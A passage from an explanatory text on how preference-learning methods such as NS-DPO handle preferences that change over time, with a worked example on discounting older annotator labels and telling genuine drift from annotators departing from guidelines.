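where t is the date of the comparison, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With weekly steps and γ = 0.8, a comparison from last week has a weight of 1, and one from twelve weeks ago has a weight of about 0.09. A simpler alternative, the sliding window, gives recent comparisons full weight and drops the rest.

The right value of γ depends on how fast preferences change. In their theoretical analysis, Son and colleagues set it to 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is a limit on the total drift, d is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps. If B quadruples, the discount per step doubles, for example from 5% to 10%. The formula assumes that the developer knows B, but in practice they would have to estimate it from anchors or guess.

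In experiments with a Llama 2 model, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary methods. The gain was largest when most of the preferences had reversed shortly before the present, leaving few examples of the new ones. Without drift, NS-DPO did as well as the ordinary method. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the change, made little difference. All the drift was artificial. In one test, the researchers took the labels from one reward model before a chosen date and from another after it. They also scored every method against the newest preferences, so the results hold only where the newest labels are the right ones.

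Two later methods make the same assumption. *PEARL* (2026) is designed to forget selectively when only some preferences change. In a simulation where 75% of users reversed their preferences over the first three of ten rounds, it finished 3.6 points ahead of a method that did not explore. The researchers did not test continuous drift, arguing that preferences settle after a transition, but the classroom observers described earlier kept changing for nearly two years. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the current preference from a few examples supplied with each request, without retraining. Its theoretical analysis also uses response times, because choices alone are not enough to identify what people want.

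Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 50% of the time in the first eight weeks of a campaign and 65% of the time in the last four. If they have departed from the guidelines, the recent labels should be given less weight.

| Treatment of the labels | Weighted share for the longer response | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All weeks count equally | 55% | 0.20 |
| Older weeks count less (γ = 0.8) | 60% | 0.39 |
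| Recent weeks count less (the same weights reversed) | 52% | 0.06 |
| Last four weeks discarded | 50% | 0 |

Discounting the older weeks brings the model closer to the correct gap of 0.62 if users now prefer longer responses. But if the annotators have drifted from guidelines that do not reward length, the gap should be 0, and discounting those weeks nearly doubles the error.

The labels fit both explanations equally well, so the developer needs other evidence. Experts can judge the disputed pairs against the current guidelines if the goal is to follow them, or a new sample of users can judge the pairs if the goal is to please users. If annotators have only become careless, neither period's preferences are out of date. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting when preferences have genuinely changed, and using training methods that tolerate noisy labels when the changes are random.

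Users may start to prefer shorter answers at the same time as tired annotators stop checking facts. Discounting the old labels would then capture the new preference but lose the better fact-checking. The developer should instead keep the old labels for comparisons that depend on accuracy, and use the recent ones where both responses are correct and differ only in length.
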